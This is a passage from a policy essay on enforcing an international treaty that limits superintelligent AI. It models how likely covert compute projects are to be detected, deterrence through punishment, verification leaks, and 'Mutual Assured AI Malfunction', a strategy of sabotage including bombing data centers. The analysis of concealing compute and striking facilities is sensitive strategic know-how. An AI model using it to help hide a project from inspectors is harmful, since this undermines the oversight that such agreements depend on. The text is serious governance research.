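| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times as large | 91% |
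| 100 times as large | 99% |

A decisive prize therefore weakens deterrence. If B believes that the first state with superintelligence will dominate all the others, G is enormous, and no realistic search reaches the last row of the table. Success would also protect B from punishment, since nobody could impose sanctions on a state that had become overwhelmingly strong, whereas an ordinary treaty violator still has to worry about being found out afterwards.

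Making a covert project take longer is the best way to compensate for imperfect detection. With a 30% annual chance of discovery, a state would catch 51% of a rival's two-year projects, which deters the rival only if the loss from being caught is at least about as large as the gain from succeeding. It would catch 97% of ten-year projects, so the rival would expect to lose by cheating even if the gain were thirty times the loss. In this simple model, a cap that keeps a hidden project ten years from its goal deters cheating more than a large increase in the penalty.

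The parties can also try to make the prize, G, smaller. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), two RAND researchers, propose a strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI) called AGI Rideout, in which the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against fast-changing AI weapons. If a rival's breakthrough could not produce a quick victory, G would be smaller. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) likewise argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military strength, which could prove too costly or not work. But deterrence depends on B's own estimate of G, and American research reports may not persuade a government that already believes the prize is decisive.

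B's fear of losing control of the AI would also reduce G, since a system that B could not control might endanger B as well. Fear of State A would raise G, because if B suspects that A has a hidden factory, the gain from cheating includes not being left behind. Each government therefore has an interest in proving to the other that it is not cheating.

L is hard to estimate because it is the damage that A could do multiplied by the chance that A would do it. American and British leaders kept their evidence about Biopreparat private because they needed Moscow's help elsewhere, and any government planning to cheat would know of such cases. Suppose A's punishment would cost B 10 units, and a successful project would gain B 4. If B is sure that A would punish it, A needs to catch 29% of projects to deter B. If B thinks A would act only one time in five, L falls to 2 and A needs to catch 67%.

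Plan A deals with this problem by letting each side destroy the data centers that the other builds after the deal. Kokotajlo described two ways to do this in the 80,000 Hours interview. New chips could stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code. Or each side could build in a third country close to its rival, with American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, because seizing them there would be less likely to start a war than bombing the rival's home territory.

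Kokotajlo's interviewer raised an objection she credited to Tom Davidson. A state that destroyed its rival's chips would expect to lose its own in return, and by the 2030s most of its economy might depend on them. A rival might therefore bet that no state would destroy its chips. Kokotajlo wants the attacker to suffer heavy losses too, so that governments don't destroy each other's data centers over a trade dispute. But he conceded that if a breach looked probably safe, other states might be "too chicken" to respond, and the violator would get away with it. This is a serious weakness, because a competent cheater would choose a project that looked tolerable for as long as possible.

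A hidden project creates another problem for this kind of punishment. The codes and the foreign sites give A control over B's declared chips, but not over the chips in the factory, which were made before the deal and would keep working. If A destroyed B's declared computing without finding the factory, it would badly hurt B's economy and leave the dangerous project running.

### The case for starting early

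The AI Futures Project and MIRI's governance team both think states could enforce limits on AI if they acted soon enough, although the AI Futures Project would let legal computing grow and MIRI's team would keep training runs very small.

Delaying an agreement makes detection less useful because a hidden project then needs less time to finish. Under the AI Futures Project's assumptions, a hidden project would need about 14 years if the agreement began a year before the leading AI developers reached superintelligence, but only three and a half if it began three months before. At a 30% annual chance of discovery, the 14-year project would have a less than 1% chance of finishing undetected, and the shorter one a 29% chance. At the 10% rate for nuclear projects, the chances would be 23% and 69%. Delaying the agreement by nine months would matter more than most improvements in satellites or inspections.

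Kokotajlo argued that if a small project could move much faster than this, having no deal would be even more dangerous. He reasoned that if a hidden laboratory with 100,000 chips could reach superintelligence in two years, the leading companies, with far more chips, could do it in a few months.

That is a good argument for trying to reach an agreement, but it does not show that the agreement would hold. If progress needs so few chips, the race is more dangerous, but the treaty is also harder to enforce, and the greater danger does not make enforcement any easier. Confidence that the agreement would hold depends mostly on the AI Futures Project's estimate of how slowly a hidden project would move, which nobody has tested. Kokotajlo accepts that even a small project would become dangerous over decades. He sees an advantage in letting the open projects advance, because regulators could adjust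 their pace to keep them ahead of a possible hidden one, though he expects the hidden one would steal much of their progress.

MIRI's limits, by contrast, are so low that even a cluster far too small to be dangerous would break them, so A could act on the discovery of a few dozen chips. But with limits this low, A would also miss many violations and get more false alarms from innocent owners of small clusters. MIRI's approach works best if a state that breaks the limit is still far from building dangerous AI, which again depends on starting before algorithms make small clusters powerful.

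Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic about the search. They divide enforcement into stopping violations at monitored sites, keeping new chips inside the monitored system, and finding the chips outside it. Inspectors who could not verify a monitored site could always cut its power, and governments that lost track of new chips could halt the factories. There is no such fallback for chips in an unknown building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden chips is the first of the three to fail.

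Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusion fits the detection tests, but it is compatible with the AI Futures Project's optimism. They cannot rule out hidden sites of up to 100,000 H100e, and the covert project in the AI Futures Project's scenario has 500,000 H100e and still needs more than a decade. Koopmanschap and Barten disagree with the AI Futures Project about how few chips would be dangerous. They also consider only the size of a hidden project, not how long it has to stay hidden or what other states would do after finding it. They caution against putting all the research money into detection, because progress may be harder there than in monitoring known sites or tracking new chips.

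### When more inspection means less agreement

Daley expects better verification to create its own problems. He starts from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough to know that its rival is complying, but what it sees may help it win a war. When checking compliance would reveal too much, no agreement satisfies both sides.

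The trade-off depends partly on the technology. Daley cites work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that compares missile silos with biological weapons. A silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use, so states can count silos by satellite without learning much else. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or germs for weapons, and finding out which will show an inspector the company's trade secrets. An AI cluster is in between, because it is big and conspicuous like a silo, but the same chips can serve customers, analyse intelligence and plan military operations.

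Inspectors who checked State B's training runs could learn how fast B can mobilise its computing, where its bottlenecks are and which sites work for the military. AI makes this leak of information worse, since software can combine harmless-looking totals with satellite images and job advertisements, and a rival can store today's data and analyse it later with better tools. Daley thinks this could create a vicious circle in which B restricts access because it fears spying, State A becomes less certain and asks for more access, and B's fear increases.

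Technical analysis cannot settle how much certainty is enough. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Inspections mattered because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley also recalls the argument over muffling an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavity. Opponents of a ban cited this real method as proof that cheating was possible, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to use in secret.

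The same thing can happen with an AI search. Under the earlier formula, a search has to be able to catch 79% of hidden projects to bring A's suspicion down from 20% to 5%. If opponents of the treaty insist on 1%, it has to catch 96%. Politicians can easily demand the stricter standard, but meeting it might require opening military bases to inspection.

Daley proposes technical bodies that would measure how much each monitoring method reveals beyond whether a state is complying, and let the inspected state check what inspectors collected and kept. He calls this "filterability". Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley accepts that nobody knows whether this would work for a whole agreement against a hostile state. He also wants joint tests before negotiators settle their positions, as scientists did for the nuclear test ban. That work took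 two decades, and AI negotiators have less time than that.

The vicious circle is plausible, and Iraq illustrates part of it, because Saddam Hussein cared more about keeping Iran unsure whether he had banned weapons than about convincing the United States that he had none. But Daley gives no evidence of how strong the effect would be, and rival armies have sometimes accepted intrusive inspections, including at their missile plants. The problem is probably worst at military data centers, where inspectors would be close to other secrets. Searching with satellites and foreign factory records requires no access to State B's secret sites, so it does not start the circle.

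Daley's model also assumes that both states want warning more than they want to win. He says a leader who expected a lasting monopoly would have little reason to join, so a very large G threatens the negotiations as well as compliance.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states could deter one another without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that any state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by cyberattack and, if necessary, by bombing data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think the superpowers are already in this position, because an AI project is relatively easy to sabotage.

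Sabotage would be a stronger deterrent than sanctions if it worked, because it takes away the gain from cheating as well as causing a loss. But a state can only sabotage computing that it can find. The threat is most credible against large, well-known commercial data centers and does little to deter a project in a converted factory. It may even encourage one, because a government that expects attacks on its known sites has a good reason to build others in secret.

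The idea has started to reach mainstream policy writing. *Superpowers and AGI*, a CNAS study that Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama, published on 27 August 2026, discusses bombing Chinese data centers, sabotage by infiltrators, and cyberattacks, and suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Wilkins (2026) reported on the study in September under the headline *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, but Stokes's recommendations are more cautious. He wants the United States to hold an exercise to test "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to find better ways of tracking what goes into AGI projects.

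CNAS also warns that AGI might arrive gradually and without anyone outside noticing, which would make such an intervention difficult to plan. An attacker would need to know when its rival was close to AGI, as well as where the rival's chips were. If it attacked too early, it would start a conflict over a project that might have failed, and if it waited too long, the model might already have been copied to other sites.

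Uncertainty about whether a project exists makes sabotage more dangerous than an inspection. Suppose State A, after its searches, thinks there is a 9% chance that State B has a hidden cluster, and bombs the most suspicious building in State B. There would be a 91% chance that B had no hidden cluster. The invasion of Iraq shows that governments can act on a suspicion like that while believing it is nearly certain.
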